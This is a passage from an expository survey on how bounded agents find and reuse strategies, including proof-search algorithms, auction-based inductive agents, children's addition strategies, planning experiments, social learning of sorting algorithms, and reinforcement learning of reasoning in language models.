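The drawback is *c*, which covers the search for the proof. It doesn't depend on the input, but it doubles with every extra bit in the proof. There are about 2^1001 candidates of up to 1,000 bits (only 125 characters), so the formula for *c* gives more than 10^302 steps. A computer that did a billion billion steps per second would need more than 10^284 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. The factor of 5 would therefore matter only for unimaginably large matrices.

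Amortising *c* over many inputs wouldn't make the algorithm practical either. Hutter points out that the search for proofs could continue from one input to the next, so the agent would incur *c* only once, but the agent would never finish even that one search. He suggests that a program that searches for proofs more cleverly could reduce the constants, and he presents his own result partly as a warning about theorems that ignore constants.

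### Hypotheses that bid for decisions

Both of these search methods are for well-specified problems. Many decisions aren't well specified, and the agent learns only the reward from the option it chose. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) ask what it would mean to choose rationally among computable strategies in this situation.

One of their examples is a choice between a guaranteed payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Standard decision theory requires the agent to compute the digit, which it almost certainly can't do. If it can't predict such digits better than chance, taking the 0.6 seems right. The theory should explain how an agent could learn this by facing many such choices.

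The agent has a list of *hypotheses*. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- **It doesn't overestimate.** Its own estimates of its rewards are, on average and in the long run, no higher than what it gets.
- **It rejects big promises only for a reason.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice, and in those tests the hypothesis must fall further and further short of its promises.

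An auction meets both conditions. Each hypothesis bids the smaller of its wealth and the reward it promises. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward the agent actually gets. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, so even one with a bad record can eventually bid enough to be tried again.

In the π example, suppose a cautious hypothesis always recommends the 0.6, promises 0.6, and has enough wealth to bid that much. A bold hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.9. The bold one wins whenever it can bid more than 0.6, but it gets back only 0.5 on average, so it loses at least 0.1 per win and soon runs out of wealth. After that, it can win only as often as its allowance permits. The allowances shrink over time, so the agent eventually takes the 0.6 in nearly every round.

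Oesterheld and colleagues proved more general versions of this. If some option reliably gives at least a certain reward, and a fast enough hypothesis can identify the option and that minimum, the agent's average reward is at least that high in the long run. The same holds for the average reward of options whose rewards look random to anyone with the agent's computing power.

The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1 for it. The agent would never follow this recommendation, so it could never test the hypothesis and would have no good reason to reject it.

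The auction is a fixed rule, so the agent avoids an infinite regress of deciding how to choose a hypothesis. Unlike the saver's habits, it has been proven to select well eventually. A bounded-optimal program, by contrast, is usually too hard to find.

But "in the end" can be a very long time. An agent could choose terribly for its first billion rounds and still meet both conditions, because they only concern the limit. How soon it chooses well depends on details that the conditions leave open, such as the size of the allowance. One allowance that Oesterheld and colleagues give as an example is 1 ÷ *t* in round *t* for the first hypothesis on the list, and 1 ÷ (100*t*) for the tenth. Replacing *t* with its square root also satisfies their requirements. Here is what the two allowances mean for the π example if the bold hypothesis comes first on the list and the tenth is a new one that promises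 more than 0.6:

| Allowance | Wins for the bold hypothesis in 1,000 rounds, on average | Rounds before the tenth hypothesis can outbid 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ÷ *t* | At most 75 | About 6 × 10^25 |
| 1 ÷ √*t* | At most 618 | About 940 |

With the smaller allowance, the agent spends little time on the bold hypothesis but would run out of rounds before trying the tenth, even if the tenth could predict the digits perfectly. With the larger one, it tries the tenth fairly soon but may spend most of the first 1,000 rounds following bad recommendations. Oesterheld and colleagues don't claim to say how an agent should use ten hours of computing on a given problem, and they argue that no theory could do so for every problem. An agent with a limited number of rounds would do better to put promising hypotheses near the top of its list, which requires some idea of which ones are promising.

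## How people discover new strategies and pass them on

A strategy has to exist before an agent can test it, and many children learning to add invent their own. Within months of learning one method from their teachers, they use a faster one that nobody taught them.

Suppose a child has to add 2 and 5. At school, she has learned to count out two fingers, count out five more, and then count all seven. Psychologists call this the sum strategy. Older children use the min strategy, in which they start from the larger number and count on: "five, six, seven." Its name is short for "minimum", because the number of steps equals the smaller of the two numbers. Two other strategies fall in between:

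| Strategy | What the child counts for 2 + 5 | Steps for 2 + 5 | Steps for 1 + 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 to 2, 1 to 5, then 1 to 7 | 14 | 50 |
| Shortcut sum | 1 to 7 in one go | 7 | 25 |
| Counting from the first number | 3 to 7 | 5 | 24 |
| Min | 6 to 7 | 2 | 1 |

### Children who invented a way to add

The psychologists Robert Siegler and Eric Jenkins recorded children making this change in a 1989 study. They observed each child often throughout the period of change and analysed every trial, an approach that Siegler and Crowley (1991) describe in *The microgenetic method*. Siegler and Jenkins saw eight children aged four and five once a week for 11 weeks, and read them about 15 addition problems each time. After each problem, they asked how the child had got the answer and said whether it was right.

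*Strategy Shifts Without Impasses* (Jones and VanLehn, 1991) reports that seven of the eight children started using the min strategy. The videotapes show that the experimenters didn't help them.

Children can discover a new strategy without getting stuck on a problem, whereas many computer models of learning change a procedure only when they get stuck. Siegler and Jenkins tried to make children get stuck by including problems such as 23 + 1, which are very tedious with the sum strategy. But the children first used the min strategy on 2 + 5, 4 + 1, 3 + 1, 1 + 24, 5 + 2 and 4 + 3. All of these except 1 + 24 are easy, and some children had already solved the same problem correctly with an older method. The large numbers did lead children who had already discovered the min strategy to use it more.

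Children took longer than usual on the problem where they made the discovery and on the ones just before it. They may have been trying something out, and their error rates don't suggest they found these problems especially hard. People can therefore discover a new strategy without failing first, at least when it gives the same answers as the old one with less work.

The children also seem to have avoided bad strategies. They got about 15% of problems wrong, but Siegler and Jenkins found no evidence of a child using a method that was wrong in principle (Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland, 2014, *Two Plus Three Is Five*). This is surprising if children search by trial and error, because most of the many ways to change the sum strategy, such as counting the first number twice and ignoring the second, give wrong answers. Either children rarely think of these methods or they reject them before trying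 them.

### A model that filters out bad strategies

In *SCADS*, Shrager and Siegler (1998) built a computer simulation that rejects bad strategies before using them. It starts with the sum strategy and a memory for the answers to earlier problems. One part of the program proposes new strategies by changing the steps of old ones, and another rejects those that don't meet the requirements of addition. In *The application and development of an addition goal sketch*, Baroody, Tiilikainen and Tai (2006) call the knowledge behind this check a "goal sketch", a basic understanding of what addition is for and how its parts fit together.

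For example, a child using the sum strategy counts every finger twice, once when raising it and again in the final count. Removing the repetition gives the shortcut sum, which still includes both numbers and passes the check. Leaving out the second number would save even more work, but that version should fail the check.

The simulation discovers the same strategies as children, in the same order, and without failing first. It uses a new strategy narrowly until challenging problems arise. An earlier paper, *Strategy Discovery as a Competitive Negotiation between Metacognitive and Associative Mechanisms* (Crowley, Schrager and Siegler, 1997), argued that a model needs both learned associations and some monitoring of its own strategies, because children's behaviour is varied but stays within limits.

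Hansen and colleagues object that the simulation changes strategies much faster than the children did, and that nobody has explained how a child would acquire the filter. The second objection is more serious, because telling which procedures are valid ways to add is a large part of finding one.

### Discovery without a filter

Hansen and colleagues built a model without a filter, a reinforcement learner that begins with the sum strategy and a weak habit of carrying on through the number words. To solve 2 + 3, the child says "one, two" as she raises two fingers, and is then supposed to start again from one. Occasionally she continues out of habit with "three, four, five". If she recognises 5 as the answer and stops there, she has reached the right answer in fewer steps, which makes her more likely to do it again.

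The min strategy comes from a different shortcut. After raising three fingers many times, the child remembers what three raised fingers look like, so she can skip counting them and count on from three. She learns to start with the larger number because this gets her to the answer sooner.

The model got 13.4% of problems wrong, close to the children's 15%, and its errors didn't include counting the same number twice. But it learned each of its ten problems separately, and none had a total above 5, so it can't explain how a child who discovers the min strategy on 4 + 1 comes to use it on 3 + 22. The model also needs less of a filter because the researchers built in a tendency that happens to lead towards good strategies.

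Jones and VanLehn found another way to reach the shortcut sum strategy. While a child counts on her first hand, the number she has just said equals the number of fingers she has raised, so she can use either to tell when to stop. After enough practice, their program uses only the fingers. It then no longer needs to restart the count for the second hand, so it keeps counting up to the total.

Teaching may also determine the order in which children discover strategies. *Rational cascades in strategy discovery* (Giles, Perfors and Mollica) describes a model that considers every procedure it can build from a few simple operations, such as counting and comparing two numbers, and favors those that are simple, fast and accurate. Without a teacher, the model starts by counting from the first number and then moves to the min strategy, skipping the two slow strategies that children use first. When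 it begins by trying to reproduce what a teacher did, it goes through all four strategies in the order shown in the table above.

This explains why children start with slow methods, but the third step is doubtful, since Hansen and colleagues say that children rarely count from the first number. They also cite an experiment in which children who hadn't yet discovered the min strategy saw someone use it and rated it above an incorrect one. These children could tell a good strategy from a bad one, though they may not use this ability when they make discoveries themselves. Giles and colleagues therefore go too far when they also say that there is no evidence that children monitor their own strategies, and that children often have little insight into what they are doing.

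### Paying to look ahead

Adults usually plan in their heads, so researchers can't observe the steps. Mouselab-MDP gets them to plan on a screen. It extends Mouselab from choices between gambles to choices between routes. ("MDP" stands for Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions.) The participant guides a spider through a maze in which every location hides a gain or a loss. Before moving, she can click on a location to see its value, usually for a fee. Her score is the total value of the locations on her route minus the fees. Her clicks show which information she used and in what order.

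In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (2022), Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues derived the best planning strategies for tasks of this kind. People's planning changed with the environment and was broadly consistent with these strategies, although it differed from them in systematic ways. So people often plan fairly well, but these results don't explain how they learned to.

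He and Lieder (2024), in *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies*, designed a maze whose best strategy people were unlikely to know. Exactly one branch starts with a gain. At the far end of that branch are two locations, one worth 50 points and the other −50. A click costs 1 point next to the start, 3 points in the middle and 30 points at the far end. The best strategy is:

1. Click on the locations next to the start until it's clear which branch begins with a gain.
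2. Click on one of the two far locations on that branch.
3. Go there if it shows 50, and go to the other one if it shows −50.

The 30-point click is worthwhile because it replaces a gamble worth 0 on average with a guaranteed 50. But people can easily use too many points on clicks. In a maze with three branches, each with one near location, one middle location and two far ones, revealing everything would take 192 points.

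He and Lieder recruited 420 people, of whom 378 finished. They excluded those who never clicked on anything, which left 349. Each person did 120 trials. The instructions gave the highest and lowest possible values and the score that the best strategy could achieve, but not the fees.

### How many people found the strategy

The share of people using the best strategy rose from 0.79% in the first trial to 28.57% in the last. (Neither figure matches a whole number of people out of 349, but they match 3 and 108 out of the 378 who finished. He and Lieder may have calculated them before leaving anyone out, in which case the final share of the 349 would be about 31%.)

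The regression that He and Lieder report doesn't fit this rise from 0.79% to 28.57%. It predicts the chance that a person uses the strategy from the trial number, and its coefficients imply an increase from 21.6% to 22.4%. The slope would have to be about 80 times as steep to fit the rise.

A jump in the first few trials followed by a level stretch could explain part of the difference, because this kind of regression can't fit such a curve. But He and Lieder also report a test that compares every trial with every later one. Its result means the later trial had the higher share in about 96% of pairs, so the strategy must have kept spreading. The printed slope may be a mistake. The first and last percentages are a better guide to how much people learned.

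Most people never found the strategy. According to a second regression, the average score started at about −9 and rose by only about one point over the whole experiment. Since only the best strategy reliably earns a positive score, a person who didn't find it would have scored about as well by picking a route at random without clicking.

He and Lieder assumed that nobody knew the strategy beforehand, which is plausible because it's so specialised. But people also didn't know the fees, or that the two far locations always had opposite values. Someone who learned these facts could have worked out the strategy by ordinary reasoning. The experiment therefore measures a mixture of learning about the maze and learning how to plan.

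### Learning which thoughts to have

He and Lieder explain how people discover strategies with *metacognitive reinforcement learning*, in which a person learns from rewards which steps of thinking to take. In this account, planning is a meta-level decision process whose actions are clicking and stopping. A strategy is a set of weights on features of these actions, which might include how far a location is from the start and how often the person has clicked there before.

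The value of a step is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights, and the model is more likely to take steps with higher values:

**chance of a step = exp(value of the step ÷ *τ*) ÷ sum of the same quantity over all available steps**

A small *τ* means that the model nearly always takes the step with the highest value, and a large one makes its choices more random. After each trial, an algorithm called Reinforce changes the weights:

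**new weights = old weights + *α* × sum over steps of (*γ*^(*t*−1) × reward × *g*)**

Here *α* is the learning rate, *t* is the step number, and *γ* reduces the influence of later steps. The last term, *g*, is the gradient of the step's log probability. Moving the weights in this direction makes the step more likely. The weights move this way if the reward is positive and the opposite way if it's negative.

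Suppose a learner's only feature is "far", with a weight of 0, so she is equally likely to click on a near location or a far one. She clicks on a far location and loses 20 points on the trial. With *τ* = 1 and a learning rate of 0.05, the weight changes by 0.05 × (−20) × 0.5 = −0.5, and the chance that she starts with a far location next time falls from 50% to 38%. If she had gained 20 points, that chance would have risen to 62%.

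In this example, the click gets credit for the result of the whole trial, as in the usual version of the algorithm. The formula He and Lieder print uses only the reward from the step itself. A 30-point click always loses points on its own, so a learner who judged it by that reward alone would never find out that it was worthwhile.

In strategy selection learning, a person picks from a fixed list of strategies. In this model, every combination of weights is a different strategy, so she can find ones that nobody listed in advance. When He and Lieder chose the model's settings to suit the task, it learned the best strategy from scratch.

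But the researchers supplied the model's features. The 2024 version of the paper has 63 (68 in the version published in 2025), including seven about how far locations are from the start and a rule for stopping, which He and Lieder added so that the model could represent the best strategy in this maze. The model therefore doesn't explain how a person would think of treating far locations differently from near ones.

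### Comparing the model with its rivals

He and Lieder fitted several models to each person's clicks. One was a model that didn't learn at all, which best explained about 10% of people. This table compares the models that did learn:

| Model | What changes with practice | Share of people it explained best |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive Reinforce | The weights, depending on rewards | 61% |
| Mental habit | Steps become more likely the more often the person has taken them, whatever the result | 39% |
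| Selection from a list | Expectations about 79 ready-made strategies | Under 1% |

Selection from a list had little chance of doing well in this comparison, because He and Lieder deliberately left the best strategy off the list. They included one that they considered close to it, which looks at every near location and then at one far location chosen at random. In a maze with three branches, this strategy would look in the right branch only a third of the time and waste 30 points on the other trials. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this particular list than against the idea that people select from lists.

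The Reinforce model is also very flexible. In the 2024 version, the researchers fitted 63 starting weights and three other parameters to each person. Each person made only about 300 decisions, including decisions to stop, because people averaged just one or two clicks per trial. He and Lieder used statistical methods that penalise extra parameters, but a good fit to so few decisions doesn't show that people learn by adjusting weights.

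A better test is whether the fitted models discover the strategy as people do. With the settings that best matched people's clicks, every model found the strategy more slowly than the participants. The Reinforce model can learn the strategy and can describe people's clicks, but no single version described the clicks and also learned the strategy as fast as people did.

Some people learned suddenly. Among the 121 people whom the mental habit model fitted best, 21 revealed the whole maze early. They lost a lot of points, saw how the maze worked, and then used the best strategy. Of the other 228 people, 15 learned in a similar way. The published version of the paper suggests that the habit model fitted the 21 only because their behaviour barely changed after they found this strategy. None of the models can learn this suddenly, because they all change gradually.

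These people seem to have learned the rules of the maze and worked out what to do. *Hypothesis testing governs strategic motor learning* (2026) proposes something similar for movement, such as learning to use an unfamiliar trackpad. On this view, a person keeps making specific guesses about what has changed and rejecting those that conflict with what happens, until she finds the right rule. Someone who learns this way might show no progress for many trials and then suddenly do everything right.

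### Three attempts to speed up the model

He and Lieder (2025), in *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery*, tested whether the model was slow because it lacked something that people have. They used the same data and added three mechanisms, alone and in combination:

- **Rewards for useful information.** The model gets an immediate reward when a click improves its plan. Suppose a person intends to go to a far location, and a click reveals that it's worth −50. If she treats the unseen alternative as worth 0, switching to it improves her plan by 50 points, so the click earns a reward of 50.
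- **A personal cost of effort.** Some people dislike gathering information and others enjoy it, so each click has an extra cost or benefit that varies from person to person.
- **Thinking about when to stop.** After each click, the model calculates what it would earn by acting now, and uses that figure as the value of stopping. The plain model has to learn this value from experience.

A model with at least one of these mechanisms fitted about 70% of people better than the plain version. This is weaker support for the mechanisms than it sounds, because seven of the eight versions had at least one of them. If all eight had fitted equally well and chance had decided which came out best, it would have been one of the seven for about 88% of people.

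The mechanisms were related to how well people did:

| Mechanism in the model that fitted best | Clicks per trial, with and without it | Average score, with and without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for useful information | 1.87 and 1.25 | −2.99 and −4.69 |
| Personal cost of effort | 1.87 and 1.22 | −2.97 and −4.81 |
| Thinking about when to stop | 0.43 and 1.70 | −7.79 and −2.48 |

The people whose behaviour best fitted the last mechanism hardly clicked at all, and they did worst. This would be expected if people compare the value of stopping with that of clicking more before they know how useful clicks can be. But the researchers grouped people by their behaviour after the fact, so the table can't show that any mechanism caused good or bad performance.

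None of the additions brought the model significantly closer to people's speed of discovery, even among the people each version fitted best.

### Feedback on each step of a plan

A person planning a route sees her score only when the trial is over, and the score doesn't show which click was the mistake. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* describes a computer tutor that gives people feedback on their clicks as they practise a Mouselab-MDP task, based on the best strategy for that task. Practising with the tutor improved people's planning more than conventional training did. The benefit carried over to a more difficult task and lasted over time.

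The tutor still depends on discovery, because a computer had to derive the best strategy before the tutor could judge anyone's clicks. But it reduces how much each learner has to find out alone, as does a teacher who shows a child how to add, or anyone who lets other people watch her work.

### Passing a strategy on

Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues studied how strategies survive when people copy them (*Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*). Participants had to sort six images into a hidden order. They picked two images at a time to compare, and the two swapped places if they were in the wrong order. Participants earned more if they needed fewer comparisons.

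The experiment had 3,450 participants in 20 populations, each with 12 generations of 15 people. The first generation worked alone. Everyone after that could learn from up to three people in the previous generation by seeing their demonstrations and written descriptions. In ten populations, people could see how well the demonstrators had done before choosing whom to learn from. In the other ten, they couldn't. Each pair of populations, one of each kind, shared a first generation, so both kinds started with the same strategies.

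| Group | Average score, out of 1 | Average score in the last four generations |
|---|---|---|
| First generation, working alone | 0.33 | |
| Demonstrators' scores hidden | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Demonstrators' scores visible | 0.49 | 0.51 |

In a follow-up experiment, people worked alone for 52 trials, about as many as four generations had in total. They did better than the populations with hidden scores but worse than those with visible scores. In this task, then, copying was better than practising alone for longer only when people could use scores to choose whom to copy.

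Most people with a recognisable method used one of two sorting algorithms. *Selection sort* compares the first position with each of the others, then the second with each of those after it, and so on. It always sorts correctly and always takes 15 comparisons.

*Gnome sort* compares neighbouring positions from left to right. When two images swap, the person follows the image that moved left and keeps comparing it with its next neighbour until a pair doesn't swap. She then goes back to where she left off. Suppose the images are in the order 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, 6:

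1. She compares 2 and 3, and nothing happens.
2. She compares 3 and 1, and they swap.
3. She follows the 1 back and compares it with 2, and they swap.
4. She returns to where she was and makes the last three comparisons, and nothing moves.

This takes six comparisons instead of 15. If the images start in a random order, gnome sort takes about 11 on average. But the algorithm is harder to describe and follow, because the next comparison depends on the result of the last one, and the person has to remember where to return.

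In the first generation, 26 of the 150 people used selection sort and 20 used gnome sort. Selection sort became the most common algorithm in nine of the ten populations where scores were hidden. Gnome sort became the most common in eight of the ten where scores were visible, and more than half the people in the last two generations in those populations used it.

### Why choosing whom to copy mattered

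Gnome sort was hard to pass on. About 65% of people who learned from a high-scoring demonstrator didn't become high scorers. A strategy that most learners fail to pick up can survive only if enough people try to learn it.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of demonstrator can matter. Suppose 13% of a generation uses gnome sort, and a person who watches someone use it has a 35% chance of learning it, no matter how many users she watches. If she watches three people chosen at random, she has a 34% chance of seeing gnome sort, so about 12% of the next generation will use it. If she can see the scores of eight people and learns from the best, she has a 67% chance of seeing it, so about 24% of the next generation will use it. Gnome sort is equally hard to learn in both cases, so the difference comes from how she chooses whom to watch.

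When scores were hidden, the strategies that spread were easy to learn and explain, and selection sort was the best of these. Thompson and colleagues found that visible scores made up for gnome sort's disadvantage by leading more people to learn from its users. In another follow-up, they found that demonstrations passed on the complex algorithms better than written descriptions did.

Copying lets many bounded agents use a rare discovery without each repeating the search that produced it. A population can acquire good strategies even if most of its members are poor at searching, as long as a few find one and the others can recognise that it works. Recognising it was easy in this experiment because everyone did the same task and the computer calculated their scores. A person saving for retirement has no such scores to compare, so she may copy the method that is easiest to explain.

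*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) suggests that algorithms can improve people's performance, but that people's biases may stop them from preserving the algorithms' solutions.

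## Heuristics that form inside trained networks

Training a neural network, like copying a strategy, allows the computation spent on one search to be reused many times. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program gives the network many problems, measures its errors, and uses a method called gradient descent to change each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces those errors. The trained network can then answer a new problem by running the formula once.

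Suppose a delivery firm needs 60 seconds of computing to find each route by search, while a trained network finds an equally good route in a hundredth of a second. If training takes 1,000 hours of computing, the network will have saved that much computing after about 60,000 routes.

The network must have learned some shortcuts to answer so quickly. They exist only as parameter values, so researchers have to work them out by studying the network's behaviour or examining its parts.

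### How a penalty on complexity produces heuristics

Binz, Gershman and colleagues, in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, trained networks to choose between two options and found that some of them learned to use well-known heuristics. Each option has four numerical attributes. Each attribute has a hidden weight, which determines how much the attribute matters and whether a high value is good or bad. The network makes ten choices, is told after each one which option was better, and then starts a new task with new weights.

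Before each choice, the network takes in the attributes and the right answer from the previous one, combines them with its memory of the task so far, and estimates the four weights. (A network with this kind of memory is called recurrent.) Leaving out its uncertainty about the weights, it then calculates

**chance that A is better = Φ((*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄) ÷ (√2 × *σ*))**

Here *x*₁ to *x*₄ are A's advantages over B on the four attributes, *w*₁ to *w*₄ are the estimated weights, and *σ* is the amount of luck. The function Φ turns the result into a probability, which is 50% when the result is zero and approaches 100% as the result grows.

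Two heuristics are special cases of this formula. Weights of 1, 0, 0, 0 mean choosing by the first attribute alone, and weights of 1, 1, 1, 1 mean adding up all four. If A's advantages are 2, −1, −1 and −1, the first heuristic gives A, and the second gives B because the total is −1.

Training minimises the following quantity over a large number of tasks:

**prediction error + *β* × description length of the network**

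The description length is roughly the number of bits needed to specify the network's parameters. If *β* is zero, only accuracy matters. A larger *β* favours networks in which most parameters are zero. Binz and colleagues interpret the penalty as a measure of how much storage a procedure needs, which is different from the time it takes to run.

They trained separate networks for three environments:

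| What the network can rely on | Strategy it learned with the penalty |
|---|---|
| Attributes always come in order of importance | Uses only the first attribute |
| Higher values are always better | Adds up all four equally |
| Neither | Gives several attributes different weights |

Without the penalty on complexity, the networks still tended to use the same heuristics in the first few choices of a task, but they used more complicated weights later. So the environment determined which heuristic appeared, but the networks kept using it only because of the penalty.

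This makes sense given what each strategy has to learn from feedback. When the attributes are in order, a network that uses only the first needs to learn only whether high values are good or bad. When higher is always better, a network that adds up the attributes can choose well before it gets any feedback. Neither shortcut works in the third environment.

### Testing the predictions on people

Binz and colleagues then gave students similar tasks, in which they predicted which of two aliens would win a sports competition. Each student did 30 tasks of ten choices each.

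| What people knew | People | Correct choices | What best described them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of importance | 28 | 68% | One attribute, for 23 people |
| Higher is always better | 24 | 74% | Equal weighting, for all 24 |
| Neither | 27 | 72% | The penalised network, for 22 people |

The first result is notable because all four attributes were on the screen and people could look at them freely. Earlier studies had mostly found that people ignore information only when it takes money, time or memory to get it. The third result is weaker evidence for the original prediction because the researchers reduced the number of attributes from four to two after many people who had to learn about four did little better than guessing.

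The comparisons in the first two rows exclude the penalised network. When the researchers included it, it described people's choices better overall than the fixed heuristics did. But in the second experiment, its advantage came almost entirely from the first choice of each task. People did well on that choice because they already knew that higher was better, while the rival models had to learn this from feedback. The researchers also fitted *β* to people's choices, which let the network describe both simple and complicated strategies.

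People improved within each task but not from one task to the next, which suggests that they already knew how to use such information when they came to the laboratory. If so, the search for these shortcuts happened much earlier, and it could have taken a lot of computation because the results served many decisions. Binz and colleagues leave open whether the shortcuts came from evolution or individual experience.

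### Learning to check and backtrack

A language model is a network trained to continue text. It can solve a problem by writing out its reasoning before its answer, and developers can use reinforcement learning to improve this reasoning when a program can check the answer.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero in this way. As an updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, the developers showed the model no human examples of reasoning. They rewarded it for correct final answers, which a program checked by matching the answer or running the code, and for putting its reasoning in the required format.

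Models trained like this often check their work and go back when an approach fails. A simplified calculation shows how a reward for correct answers alone can produce these habits. Suppose a model checks its work in 10% of its attempts, and is right 70% of the time when it checks and 40% when it doesn't. The developers keep the correct attempts and train the model to write more like them. About 16% of the correct attempts include a check, so after one round of training the model checks about 16% of the time. After five rounds it checks 65% of the time. After eight rounds it checks 91% of the time, and its accuracy has risen from 43% to 67%.

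The same process can spread unwanted habits. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. This didn't affect whether its answers were right, so the reward didn't penalize it. For the final model, DeepSeek began training with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language.

If the model in the calculation had never checked its work, no correct attempt would have included a check, and training would have had nothing to spread. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) offers this kind of explanation for why some models improve much more than others. It identifies four habits, illustrated here with the puzzle of making 74 from 3, 8 and 50:

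| Habit | Example |
|---|---|
| Verification | "3 × 8 + 50 is 74, so that works." |
| Backtracking | "3 + 8 + 50 is only 61. Try multiplying." |
| Setting subgoals | "First, make 24." |
| Backward chaining | "74 − 50 is 24, so the other two must make 24." |

Models that already had these habits improved more from reinforcement learning. The researchers also gave models without the habits a small amount of training on examples, and these models then made significant gains too. This is good evidence that the habits cause the improvement, because the researchers changed them directly. The paper leaves open whether these four are the best ones for other kinds of work, such as writing a novel.

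### New strategies or more frequent ones

If training can only spread habits that a model already has, it selects strategies but doesn't discover any. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that current methods mostly work like this. Its main evidence is a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

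**1 − (1 − *p*)^*k***

In an invented example with 100 problems, a model starts with a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 90 problems and no chance of solving the other 10. After training, it has a 70% chance per attempt on each of 75 problems and no chance on the other 25.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 53% |
| 10 | 59% | 75% |
| 100 | 90% | 75% |

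The trained model is far better when each model gets one attempt, but the original overtakes it at 18 attempts. The paper found this pattern across several families of models and training methods, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. It also found that the original models could already produce the reasoning the trained ones used. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, did add new reasoning patterns.

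The measure has a weakness when *k* is large, because a model can get the right answer by luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, someone guessing at random 1,000 times has a 63% chance of hitting it. A program that checks only the answer can't distinguish lucky guesses from good reasoning.

It is also unclear when a model counts as already having a strategy. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, so it solves the whole problem about once in 29 billion attempts. If training raises the chance per step to 90%, the model solves the problem about 12% of the time. The model could already take each step before training, but the full solution is new for an agent with too little computing power to make billions of attempts.

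The model couldn't learn this by practising on the 20-step problem, because it would almost never get a reward. It could start with five-step problems, which it solves about once in 400 attempts, and move to longer ones as it improves. Such an ordering of problems by difficulty is called a curriculum. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond what it could do before training.

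Both sides could be right, but about different kinds of training. Rewarding a model on a fixed set of problems may mostly make its existing strategies more frequent, while a good sequence of problems could build longer strategies from short ones. Even the first kind helps an agent with limited computing power. In the table, the trained model does nearly as well with one attempt as the original does with ten, and the original also needs a way to recognise which of its ten answers is correct.

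### Learning how much to reason

A reward for correct answers alone gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning short. Developers can instead reward the value of the computation, for example with

**increase in the chance of a correct answer − cost per word × number of words**

Suppose a language model is trained with a reward equal to the increase in its chance of answering correctly, minus 0.001 for each word of reasoning. If 200 words raise that chance from 40% to 90%, the reward is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. On an easier question, where 200 words raise it from 95% to 99%, the reward is 0.04 − 0.2 = −0.16. Over many questions, the model learns to write more where reasoning improves its answers enough to outweigh the penalty. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) was an early application of this idea.

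More recent work applies it to agents that call a language model hundreds of times for one task, and must decide which partial results to build on and when to stop. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, gave these decisions to a separate controller, which works in a cycle:

1. **Assess:** update a short summary of what the agent has found so far.
2. **Propose:** list possible next steps, without being told how much budget remains.
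3. **Evaluate:** compare the steps' likely value with the remaining budget.
4. **Dispatch:** write instructions for the chosen step and select which earlier results to pass on, or stop and submit an answer.

They compared this with direct control, in which the model picks each action in a single call after reading the whole history. Both versions could make up to 100 calls on the first three tests below and 1,200 on the last, and calls by the controller counted. The table shows how many percentage points the controller added with each of three models:

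| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | 8.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Puzzles with coloured grids | 6.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Long chains of reasoning | 9.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Rebuilding a program from its behaviour | 1.8 | 7.8 | 1.9 |

All 12 differences favour the controller, but some are tiny. The proof test has only 30 problems, so a 1.3-point difference is less than half the marks for one proof.

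When rebuilding programs with GPT-5.5, direct control used only about 18% of its call budget, while the controller used nearly all of its own with every model. The controller may therefore have done better partly because it kept working. This can't be the whole explanation, because with Opus 4.8, direct control doubled its calls as its budget grew and gained only 2.6 points.

Planning the work can also take more computation than its benefits justify. With a budget of 400 calls instead of 1,200, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with the controller and 62.7% without it. On chess problems, the controller did worse than direct control, apparently because it sometimes kept reconsidering answers that were already correct.

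### Learning what to investigate

Dahal and colleagues' controller follows written instructions and doesn't learn from its results. In *Learning What to Investigate Next*, Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that does learn from its results. Their system, MIRA, does research in a series of investigations. Before each one, a language model reads selected evidence from earlier work and either writes an order for the next investigation or stops. A separate program carries out the order.

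A failed experiment can still be useful if it rules out a bad idea, so judging each investigation by its immediate result would be misleading. The model therefore also learns to forecast how much further improvement to expect. Leaving out credit from later investigations, the score for a decision is

**improvement now + forecast afterwards − forecast before**

Suppose the forecast is 0.20 before an experiment. The experiment fails but rules out a bad idea, so the forecast rises to 0.35. The decision scores 0 + 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15, so training makes similar decisions more likely.

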